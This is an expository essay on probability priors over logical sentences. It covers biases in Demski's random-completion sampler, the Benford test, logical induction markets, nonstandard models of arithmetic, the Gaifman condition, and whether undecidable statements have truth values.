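The earlier example of three atoms, exactly one of which is true, came from a commenter who objected that Hahn had introduced the 90% statement at the wrong point. If we condition on it only after the sampler has flipped a fair coin for every atom, each atom has probability 0.9 by symmetry.

As in that example, Hahn replied that the sampler can also draw the statistical statement itself. In a list of 10^100 atoms, fair flips make exactly 90% true with a probability of roughly 2^(−5 × 10^99). So in nearly all the runs where the 90% statement is true, the sampler kept it, or something that implies it, while most atoms were still undecided. The shortest atoms get a fair coin flip whether the sampler settles them before or after that draw.

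Even with ten atoms, most of the bias can remain. Fair flips make exactly nine of them true about 1% of the time. Suppose the sampler settles the "exactly nine" statement first in a tenth of runs, by a fair coin flip, and last in the other runs. Conditioning on that statement then gives s1 a probability of 0.56.

Demski was not convinced that the prior had a problem. Learning that exactly 90% of the atoms are true also raises the probability of general laws that would explain it, such as "φ(n) is true whenever n is not divisible by 10". Such a law applies to short and long atoms alike. Hahn's estimate leaves these laws out, so the true probability of φ(1) may not be close to 0.5.

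One respondent asked what happens when the statements follow no simple law. Suppose each statement is true with probability 0.9, independently of the others. After a very long run of observations, would the sampler give 0.9 to each of the next 10^100 statements, or something closer to 0.5 to those that are simple to describe? A defender of the sampler answered that it can draw partial theories, such as "φ(n) is true exactly when F(n) or G(n) is", where F and G are unconstrained. F(n) and G(n) then behave like two fair coin flips, so φ(n) is true with probability 3/4, and more elaborate combinations come closer to 0.9.

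The defender conceded that simple statements might still end up closer to 0.5, and a short calculation supports this. The figure of 3/4 applies when the sampler settles F(n) and G(n) before φ(n). The probability of φ(n) falls to 2/3 if each of the three is equally likely to come first, and to 1/2 if φ(n) always comes first.

Another participant argued that simple numbers should sometimes be considered more likely exceptions. If a property fails for exactly one number, and we know that number has a description shorter than 100 bits, then numbers with short descriptions are better candidates than the rest. This is a good reason for some tilt toward simple numbers when the exceptions probably follow a pattern. It doesn't justify the sampler's tilt in Hahn's example, which comes from fair coin flips and would be the same for statements with no pattern.

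### The workshop's remedies

Hahn writes that a good prior, after conditioning on a statement like "90% of these are true", should assign each of them a probability of about 0.9 unless coherence requires otherwise. This condition is hard to formalize, according to the note, and none of the remedies listed there is a complete proposal.

The fix that Hahn considers most promising is to condition on "a φ(n) drawn at random from μ is true with probability 90%" instead of "90% of the φ(n) are true". Short statements then count for more in the frequency, just as they do in the sampler's draws, so they can't all be likely exceptions. But the language has no way to refer to μ. Hahn thinks that new symbols and an extended definition of coherence might supply one. Even then, only the average over draws from μ would have to be 0.9. For example, a statement with more than 10% of the weight would have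 to be true, since its falsity alone would break the rule.

A second idea is to use compression. A list in which 90% of the statements are true carries about 0.47 bits of information per statement, so a shorter list of other sentences can determine it. In the ten-atom example, the sentence "s4 is the false one" determines the truth of all ten atoms, and a sampler that drew the ten sentences of this form with equal chances would give each atom probability 0.9. Hahn suggests that choosing groups of sentences together, or favouring expressive sentences as well as short ones, might remove the problem. But nobody at the workshop worked out such a rule, and if "s1 is the false one" is shorter than "s10 is the false one", the old bias returns.

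The note also mentions Christiano's entropy formula, which has the same kind of bias when shorter sentences get more weight. If we score only the ten atoms and their negations, and halve the weight from each atom to the next, the formula gives s1 a probability of about 0.59.

A commenter proposed drawing sentences uniformly from a finite set instead of favouring short ones. That would restore the symmetry, but someone objected in reply that it would also remove the preference for simple theories, without which the prior could not learn general laws. Workshop participants had considered a compromise: the sampler draws sentences for a while and then, at a random point, picks one of the remaining consistent assignments uniformly. Like any uniform choice, this makes the result depend on which sentences are in the set.

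### Digits too remote to compute

The atoms in Hahn's example are undecidable, but a similar problem arises for statements that PA decides. A reasoner that can't compute the 10^100th decimal digit of π should give "the digit is 7" a probability of about 1/10. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that inductive coherence, their condition on how estimates must follow provable patterns, doesn't require this. It requires the probabilities of the ten possible digits to add up to nearly 1, but doesn't determine how to divide that total among them.

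Garrabrant and colleagues describe the missing requirement with a sequence of slow programs, a tenth of which output 1. Suppose that no polynomial-time method predicts the outputs with a smaller average squared error than always answering 1/10. A good predictor should then eventually answer 1/10 for each new program until it has time to run that program. They see no reason to expect this of every inductively coherent approximation.

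A time-limited sampler may give probability 1/10 to each possible value of an unknown digit of π by accident. If its check detects that exactly one of the ten claims about the digit is true, and the claims are equally long, they all get the same probability. But the sampler would still give each value 1/10 if half of the known digits were 7.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a test where symmetry gives the wrong answer. The test uses Benford's law, under which the first digit of many naturally occurring numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The first digit is therefore 1 with frequency log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. The powers of 3 provably follow this law.

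The *Benford test* uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first term is 3^3 = 27, and the second is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of 3s with 7,625,597,484,987 levels, and each later term repeats the operation that produced the previous term. Probably nobody will ever know the first digit of the third term. An algorithm with far too little time to compute the terms passes the test if its probability for "the first digit of the nth term is 1" approaches log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, as n grows. A sampler that relied on symmetry among the nine possible first digits would answer 1/9, or about 0.111.

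Anyone can pass by writing the number 0.301 into the program, so the paper also defines a general version. The algorithm has to find the right probability p for every *irreducible pattern*, which is roughly a sequence of decidable sentences whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin. To make this precise, let a program of K bits select some of the sentences within the time limit. Among the first m that it selects, the share of theorems must differ from p by less than

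c × K × √(log log m) / √m,

where c is a constant for the whole pattern. This bound shrinks about as slowly as it must for a truly random sequence to stay within it. Whether the first digits in the Benford test form such a pattern is a conjecture, though any fast-growing sequence with the same property would serve.

The paper gives an algorithm that passes the general version. It estimates a sentence's probability from a class of similar sentences, much as an insurer uses the accident record of similar drivers. It searches short programs that define classes containing the sentence, and counts how many earlier members a limited proof search has proved or refuted. For each candidate probability, it also tries programs that select part of a class, to check whether the frequency there differs significantly. It chooses the candidate for which the strongest contrary evidence from these comparisons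 is weakest.

If the proof search and the selecting programs may run for time T on the Nth sentence, the whole algorithm needs time proportional to T × N^4 × log T. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical, but they think the main drawback is that the algorithm is not designed to satisfy the laws of probability, even in the limit.

### Programs that hold back their predictions

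Demski argues that the program-drawing sampler probably doesn't learn frequencies, even though it draws programs much as Solomonoff's prior does, and Solomonoff's prior learns the bias of a coin.

Suppose an unconstrained predicate S records the flips of a coin that gives "true" 30% of the time. We condition on the first N − 1 flips and ask for the probability of S(N). We consider only the first program the sampler draws, and only programs that print sentences of the form "S(n)" or "not S(n)".

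Some of these programs imitate a biased coin and predict every flip. Those that have been right so far give S(N) a probability close to 0.3. But each flip eliminates a share of them, so their total weight shrinks exponentially. Even for programs that imitate a 30% coin exactly, the total weight falls by a factor of about 3 × 10^26 over 100 flips.

Other programs make no predictions about flips before the Nth, so no earlier flip can eliminate them. Such a program only has to specify N, which takes about 2 log₂ N bits. For N = 100, that reduces its weight by a factor of 10,000. So for large N, these programs far outweigh the ones that have predicted every flip. Because the earlier flips haven't narrowed down these programs, their predictions for S(N) can be far from 0.3.

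A rule without exceptions doesn't cause this problem, because a program that states the rule keeps all its weight while programs that start late lose theirs. The program-drawing sampler can therefore learn that a law always holds, but it may fail to learn that something happens 30% of the time. Solomonoff's prior avoids the problem because its programs print their bits in order and can't skip the early ones.

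Demski presents this as a proof sketch with a gap. Later draws don't help much, since they come from the same distribution and only fill in what the first program left open. But programs that predict some of the earlier flips and skip others might conceivably let the prior succeed. Demski thinks this very unlikely, because any group of programs that learns has to make predictions that could fail to eliminate its bad members. Demski also expects a similar argument to apply to the original sampler, which draws single sentences.

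### Pricing sentences in a market

*Logical Induction* describes a method that learns both frequencies and logical relations without sampling completions. It treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The prices change from day to day as a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. Traders are programs that use past and current prices to compute what to buy and sell. Their running time grows at most polynomially with the number of days.

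We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that passes the truth-table check with the theorems proved so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits the market.

Under this criterion, prices come to reflect frequencies. Suppose the market keeps pricing claims of the form "this remote digit of π is 7" at 5 cents. A trader can buy one share at a time and wait for the prover to settle the claim. About one share in ten pays a dollar, so the trader gains an average of 5 cents per share, and the total gain grows without limit. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient trading rule can pick out digits that are 7 more or less often than the rest.

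Prices come to respect logical relations for a similar reason. Suppose a new list of ten statements appears each day, and the theory proves that exactly nine of them are true. If the ten prices add up to 8.90 dollars, a trader can buy one share of each and eventually receive 9 dollars. The sums must therefore approach 9, even if nobody can yet tell which statement is false. If the theory decides every statement and the exception is unpredictable in the same sense as the digits, each price must also approach 0.9. The criterion also implies inductive coherence, and the limiting prices are coherent, so they correspond to a mixture of completions.

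But the theorem about frequencies covers only sentences that the theory decides. The theory never decides Hahn's atoms, so bets on them never pay out and no trader can profit from the record of earlier ones. For a single list of ten undecidable atoms, prices that converge to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on would satisfy the logical constraints, because they add up to 9 and correspond to a mixture of completions. Logical induction therefore fixes the problem with remote digits but doesn't guarantee a probability of 0.9 in Christiano's original example.

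The paper constructs a logical inductor in three steps:

1. List all the polynomial-time traders, and scale down each one's trades so that it can't lose more than a fixed budget.
2. Combine them into a single trader, with less weight on those further down the list. If any trader could exploit the market, the combined one could too.
3. On day n, set prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars, however the sentences turn out.

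The gains permitted in step 3 add up to less than 1 dollar over all days, so the combined trader never exploits the market. Suitable prices exist because the traders must respond continuously to prices. If a trader would buy a share at a low price and sell it at a high one, it does neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once.

The algorithm finds the prices by trying lists of fractions until one works. For each list, it checks all 2^k assignments of truth values to the k sentences being traded. The paper gives no definite running time, since that depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, and it calls the method "ultimately impractical".

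No program can compute how long a logical inductor takes to become accurate. If a program could compute the day after which any given theorem's price must stay above a given level, we could decide whether a sentence φ is a theorem by searching for a proof while also looking for a day when φ's price is too low. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem converges to something below 1. The logical induction criterion also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Someone could set every price to zero for the first billion days, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor.

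## Statements about all natural numbers

A random completion can also mark "0 has the property", "1 has the property" and so on all true, but mark "every number has the property" false. No proof in the theory contradicts these labels, so a better consistency test would not catch the mistake.

### A false label without a contradiction

Let C(n) stand for "n does not code a proof of a contradiction from PA". The sentence "PA is consistent" means that C(n) holds for every n. PA proves each C(n) separately, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove the general statement.

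A run of Demski's sampler that draws "PA is inconsistent" early enough therefore labels "PA is consistent" false, even though it labels each of that statement's infinitely many instances true. Logicians call such a set of sentences *ω-inconsistent*. It doesn't lead to an ordinary contradiction, because a proof can use only finitely many of the instances.

The same mistake affects claims about computer programs. One such program searches for a contradiction in PA and stops if it finds one. This program never stops, but the run labels "this program eventually stops" true. The run also labels "this program does not stop within n steps" true for every n.

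For the simplest general statements, called Π1, such errors are possible only when the statement is true and PA cannot prove it. Call a property *checkable* if a program can always determine whether a given number has it. A Π1 statement has the form "every n has the property" for some checkable property. If it is false, some number is a counterexample, and PA can prove that it is one, so every run of the ideal sampler labels the statement false. A Π2 statement has the form "for every m there is an n such that m and n have a checkable relation." The claim that there are infinitely many twin primes is Π2 because it means that for every m, there is an n above m such that n and n + 2 are both prime.

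| Form of statement | Possible labels if true | Possible labels if false |
|---|---|---|
| There is an n with a checkable property | true | true or false |
| Every n has a checkable property (Π1) | true or false | false |
| For every m there is an n (Π2) | true or false | true or false |

The label "true" on a Π1 statement is therefore always correct if the sampler's consistency test is perfect. The completion probability P is 0 for false Π1 statements and positive for true ones, because the true ones are consistent with PA. But nobody can use this as a test, since a program can only compute approximations that converge to P and can't distinguish a small positive limit from 0.

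### Numbers beyond the ordinary ones

The labels in an ω-inconsistent completion are all true in a *nonstandard* model, which has extra elements besides the ordinary numbers. Hutter and colleagues give a small example in a language with only zero and the successor step. Their model contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, … and a second row of elements that continues forever in both directions: …, a − 1, a, a + 1, …. Every element still has a successor, no two elements share one, and 0 is not the successor of anything.

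Suppose every element except a has property B. Then B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on are all true, but "every n has B" is false. The language has no name for a, because counting up from 0 never reaches the second row.

The induction axioms don't rule out the second row, because they cover only the properties that the language can express, and no formula picks out the first row. If one did, induction would imply that the first row is everything, since the first row contains 0 and the successor of each of its members.

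Nonstandard models of full PA, with addition and multiplication, are harder to picture, but a short proof shows that they exist. We add a new name c to the language, together with the axioms "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1" and so on. A contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and any finite set of them holds if c is a large enough ordinary number. The extended theory is therefore consistent, so it has a model, in which c is greater than every ordinary number.

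When such a model makes "PA is inconsistent" true, the extra element that codes the supposed proof of a contradiction doesn't correspond to any actual finite list of formulas.

### How much examples can teach

For "PA is consistent", conditioning on examples does not change the probability that the sampler labels the statement true. Each instance C(n) already has probability 1, and conditioning on a sentence with probability 1 leaves all other probabilities the same. If 60% of runs label the general statement true, the figure is still 60% after conditioning on a billion instances.

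Examples do help when they were uncertain to begin with. Suppose the language has an additional predicate B that no axiom constrains, and we learn that B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on are true. Each new fact eliminates some runs in which B fails somewhere, so "every n has B" becomes more probable. But its probability can't approach 1. The sampler might first have drawn this sentence, which we call σ:

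"PA is inconsistent, and B fails for exactly those n that code a proof of a contradiction from PA."

σ is consistent with PA. It implies B(n) for each particular n, because PA proves C(n), and it also implies that B fails somewhere. No example can eliminate a run that contains σ, so the probability of a counterexample never falls below μ(σ), the chance of drawing σ first.

Demski concedes that the probability of a generalization need not approach 1 as examples accumulate. In Demski's view this "fits with the semantics of first-order logic", which allows nonstandard models, but seems undesirable in other cases. The natural numbers are an obvious candidate, since someone who asks about all numbers usually means only 0, 1, 2 and so on.

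### The Gaifman condition

The *Gaifman condition* excludes this behavior by requiring that

P(every n has the property) = the limit, as n grows, of P(0 to n all have the property).

For any coherent P, the left side is at most the right side, and the difference is the total probability of the completions that label every instance true but the general statement false. For "PA is consistent", the limit is 1, so a sampler that gives the statement probability 0.6 misses the condition by 0.4.

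The condition affects how far confirmed examples can raise the probability of a general statement. Suppose B holds everywhere with probability 1/2, first fails at 0 with probability 1/4, first fails at 1 with probability 1/8, and so on. After ten confirmed examples, the probability of "every n has B" is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/2,048), or about 0.999, and it approaches 1 as examples accumulate. If a tenth of the total weight is moved, in equal proportion from every case, to a nonstandard model where B fails only at an extra element, the probability of "every n has B" starts at 0.45 and cannot exceed 0.45/(0.45 + 0.1), or about 0.82, however many examples are confirmed.

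Hutter and colleagues prove that the probability of a general statement tends to 1 as examples accumulate exactly when the statement meets the Gaifman condition and its initial probability is positive. After n examples, the probability that every number has property B is P(every number has B) divided by P(the first n numbers have B). This ratio tends to 1 exactly when the numerator is positive and the denominator converges to it.

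The second requirement matters too. A prior that tosses a fair coin for each B(n) satisfies the Gaifman condition for "every n has B", since both sides are 0. But after any number of examples, it still gives the next one probability 1/2 and gives the existence of a counterexample probability 1. Hutter and colleagues conclude that a prior has to take general statements into account from the start, even if it is only used to predict single cases.

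Their own construction satisfies both requirements by giving weight only to separating models. If a general statement is false in a separating model, the language has a name for some counterexample, so the list of examples eventually includes it. As the list grows, the total weight of the models with counterexamples tends to zero.

This depends on what the language can name. If we add an operator for "the one object such that …", then "the one number that lacks B" names the counterexample, the extra element a in the small model above. Checking 0, 1, 2 and so on will still never find it. Hutter and colleagues leave the operator out of their logic and know of no other way around the problem.

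### What the condition costs

For pure arithmetic, the Gaifman condition removes all randomness. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that if P is coherent over PA and meets the condition, then P assigns probability 1 to every arithmetic sentence that is true of the ordinary natural numbers and 0 to every other arithmetic sentence.

The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers. An example is the twin prime statement, that for every m there is a twin prime pair above m. If there is a pair above a given m, PA can prove it by exhibiting the pair, so the claim for m has probability 1. If there isn't, PA refutes each candidate n separately, and the Gaifman condition then gives the claim for m probability 0. The claims for m = 0, 1, 2, … therefore all have their correct values, and a second use of the condition gives the whole statement its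 correct value.

So the only completion left to sample is the set of true sentences, which is much further from being computable than the completions Demski's process builds. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, because such a formula would let us write a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. If some program's estimates converged to this P, then "the estimates for φ converge to 1" would define truth, since arithmetic can describe what any program does. So no program's estimates can converge to P, even if we don't require a bound on the error.

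Hutter and colleagues treat approximating their probabilities as an open problem, but Tarski's theorem shows that no program can do this for arithmetic. Their language can express the Peano axioms as one sentence with positive probability, so a program that approached their P could also approach P conditional on those axioms, which is arithmetical truth. *Logical Induction* rules out their proposal because it has no computable approximation. The paper also says a reasoner should avoid extreme probabilities for anything that lacks a proof or disproof. The Gaifman condition conflicts with this requirement because it gives "PA is consistent" probability 1, although PA has no proof of it.

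Gaifman and Snir, whose 1982 framework gives every arithmetical truth probability 1, deal with this by calling a probability definable if arithmetic can define its values on simple statements about the added predicates, such as "B(3) and not B(5)". They consider only these values because they determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this definition leaves out the arithmetic that made the language useful.

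They prefer to drop the Gaifman condition and keep coherence with respect to provability, which random completions satisfy. Some such probabilities are approximable, but none are computable. No program can even produce estimates that only ever rise towards P, because applying it to "not φ" would also give upper bounds on P(φ), and the two bounds together would let us compute P to any accuracy. Mercier and colleagues consider approximability alone useless in practice, because nothing limits the error at any finite stage. They note that statisticians also rely on limits, but usually know how fast their estimates converge.

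### Believing the true Π1 statements

A natural compromise is to require correct beliefs only about Π1 statements. A reasoner that came to believe all the true ones would eventually believe in the consistency of every consistent theory with checkable axioms, because the statement that such a theory is consistent is Π1.

Will Sawin and Demski studied this compromise at a workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released their report, *Computable probability distributions which converge…*, in December 2014. They proved that if a reasoner has some plausible coherence properties and its confidence in every true Π1 statement converges to 1, then it assigns arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 statements.

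A self-referential sentence shows how this can happen. Suppose a program produces a sequence of estimates for every sentence, with these properties:

- the estimates for every true Π1 statement tend to 1;
- if PA proves that φ implies ψ, and the estimates for φ tend to 1, then so do those for ψ;
- the estimates for a sentence and its negation add up to nearly 1 in the limit.

Let L be the sentence "for every m ≥ 1 there is an n > m such that the nth estimate for L is below 1/m". L is a Π2 statement because we can check any single estimate by running the program.

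Suppose L is false. Then for some m, every estimate for L after the mth is at least 1/m. For that m, this is a true Π1 statement, so the estimates for it tend to 1. The statement implies "not L", so the estimates for "not L" also tend to 1, and those for L tend to 0. But then the estimates for L eventually fall below 1/m, which is a contradiction. So L is true, and its estimates keep dropping below every positive bound. If they converge, they converge to 0.

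The estimates can't converge for every sentence, and the argument doesn't assume that they do. If they did, a program E with access to a halting solver could find a stage after which the estimate for "E returns true" never moves by more than 1/4, which gives the limit to within 1/4. Suppose E returns false if the estimate at that stage is above 1/2, and true otherwise. Whatever E returns follows from a finite calculation and the true Π1 statements, supplied by the solver, that certain programs never stop. The limit for "E returns true" is therefore 1 if E returns true and 0 if it returns false. This is a contradiction, because E returns true only if the limit is at most 3/4, and false only if it is at least 1/4.

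So no approximable and coherent P gives every true Π1 statement probability 1. Demski's sampler, for example, gives "PA is consistent" a probability below 1. In exchange, it gives every true sentence a positive probability, so it never treats a true Π2 statement as impossible.

### Whether every sentence has a truth value

So far we have counted the label "false" on "PA is consistent" as an error, which assumes that the sentence is true, and not merely true in some models. Wolfram Science's *Truth and incompleteness* traces the phrase "true but unprovable" to a similar assumption. The form of a mathematical statement made it seem that the statement had to be either true or false, so if neither it nor its negation had a proof, one of them had to be an unprovable truth.

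For arithmetic, the assumption is hard to give up. "PA is consistent" is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never stops. Anyone who denies that this claim has a definite answer must also deny that "after finitely many steps" has a definite meaning. The doubt would extend to the notion of proof, since a proof is a finite list of formulas. Mercier and colleagues describe a more practical reason to assume that the ordinary numbers are the only ones. If we will only ever make observations numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, we may want the full sequence to settle every question. They prove that the Gaifman condition holds automatically if we allow only models whose numbers are the ordinary ones.

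The *continuum hypothesis* is a harder case. It states that every infinite set of real numbers has either as many members as there are natural numbers or as many as there are real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard theory of sets, ZFC, can neither refute nor prove it if ZFC is consistent. Neither answer has consequences for any computation, unlike "PA is inconsistent", because ZFC proves the same sentences of arithmetic whether we add the hypothesis, its negation or neither.

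Gödel nevertheless thought that the continuum hypothesis had a truth value. In *What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?* (1947), written before Cohen's result, he argued that a proof of undecidability would not settle the question. It would only show that the axioms describe the world of sets incompletely, and mathematicians should look for new ones. Joel David Hamkins takes the opposite view in *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2012). Set theorists know in detail how to build universes of sets where the hypothesis holds and others where it fails. Hamkins argues that this experience would lead them to reject any new axiom that implied one kind was illusory, and that their knowledge of how the hypothesis behaves across the universes already answers the question. Solomon Feferman took a position between the two. He held that the concept of the natural numbers is clear enough for arithmetical sentences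 to be true or false, but that "arbitrary set of real numbers" is too vague to give the continuum hypothesis a definite truth value.

On Gödel's view, differing labels for a sentence reflect ignorance at best, and the wrong ones are noise. If 60% of completions label "PA is consistent" true, a predictor trained on fresh completions learns to answer 0.6, although most mathematicians would put the probability far higher. A developer who trusts PA can correct this by adding the sentence to the sampler's axioms, but the stronger theory cannot prove its own consistency either.

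Because the errors on Π1 statements are one-sided, the developer could also discard the label "false" from any such statement unless a search has found a counterexample. With unlimited searches, all the remaining labels on Π1 statements would be correct. With a time limit, though, a false statement whose first counterexample is very large would sometimes get the label "true" and never "false", so the predictor would learn to label it "true".

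If Hamkins is right about the continuum hypothesis, a probability strictly between 0 and 1 may be appropriate, and it would be a mistake to train on a single completion, because that trains the predictor to be certain. But his view doesn't justify any particular probability. Whether the predictor outputs 0.3 or 0.7 depends on the sampler's grammar, and no fact about sets makes one better than the other. It would be more informative to report that the hypothesis holds in some universes and fails in others, which a single probability can't express.

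Someone who agrees with Feferman needs to treat the two sentences differently. But the completion labels of "PA is consistent" and of the continuum hypothesis both vary from run to run, and the resulting probabilities don't indicate that only the first has a correct answer. The developer would have to make that distinction before training, by fixing the labels of the arithmetical sentences that mathematicians accept and letting only the set-theoretic ones vary.
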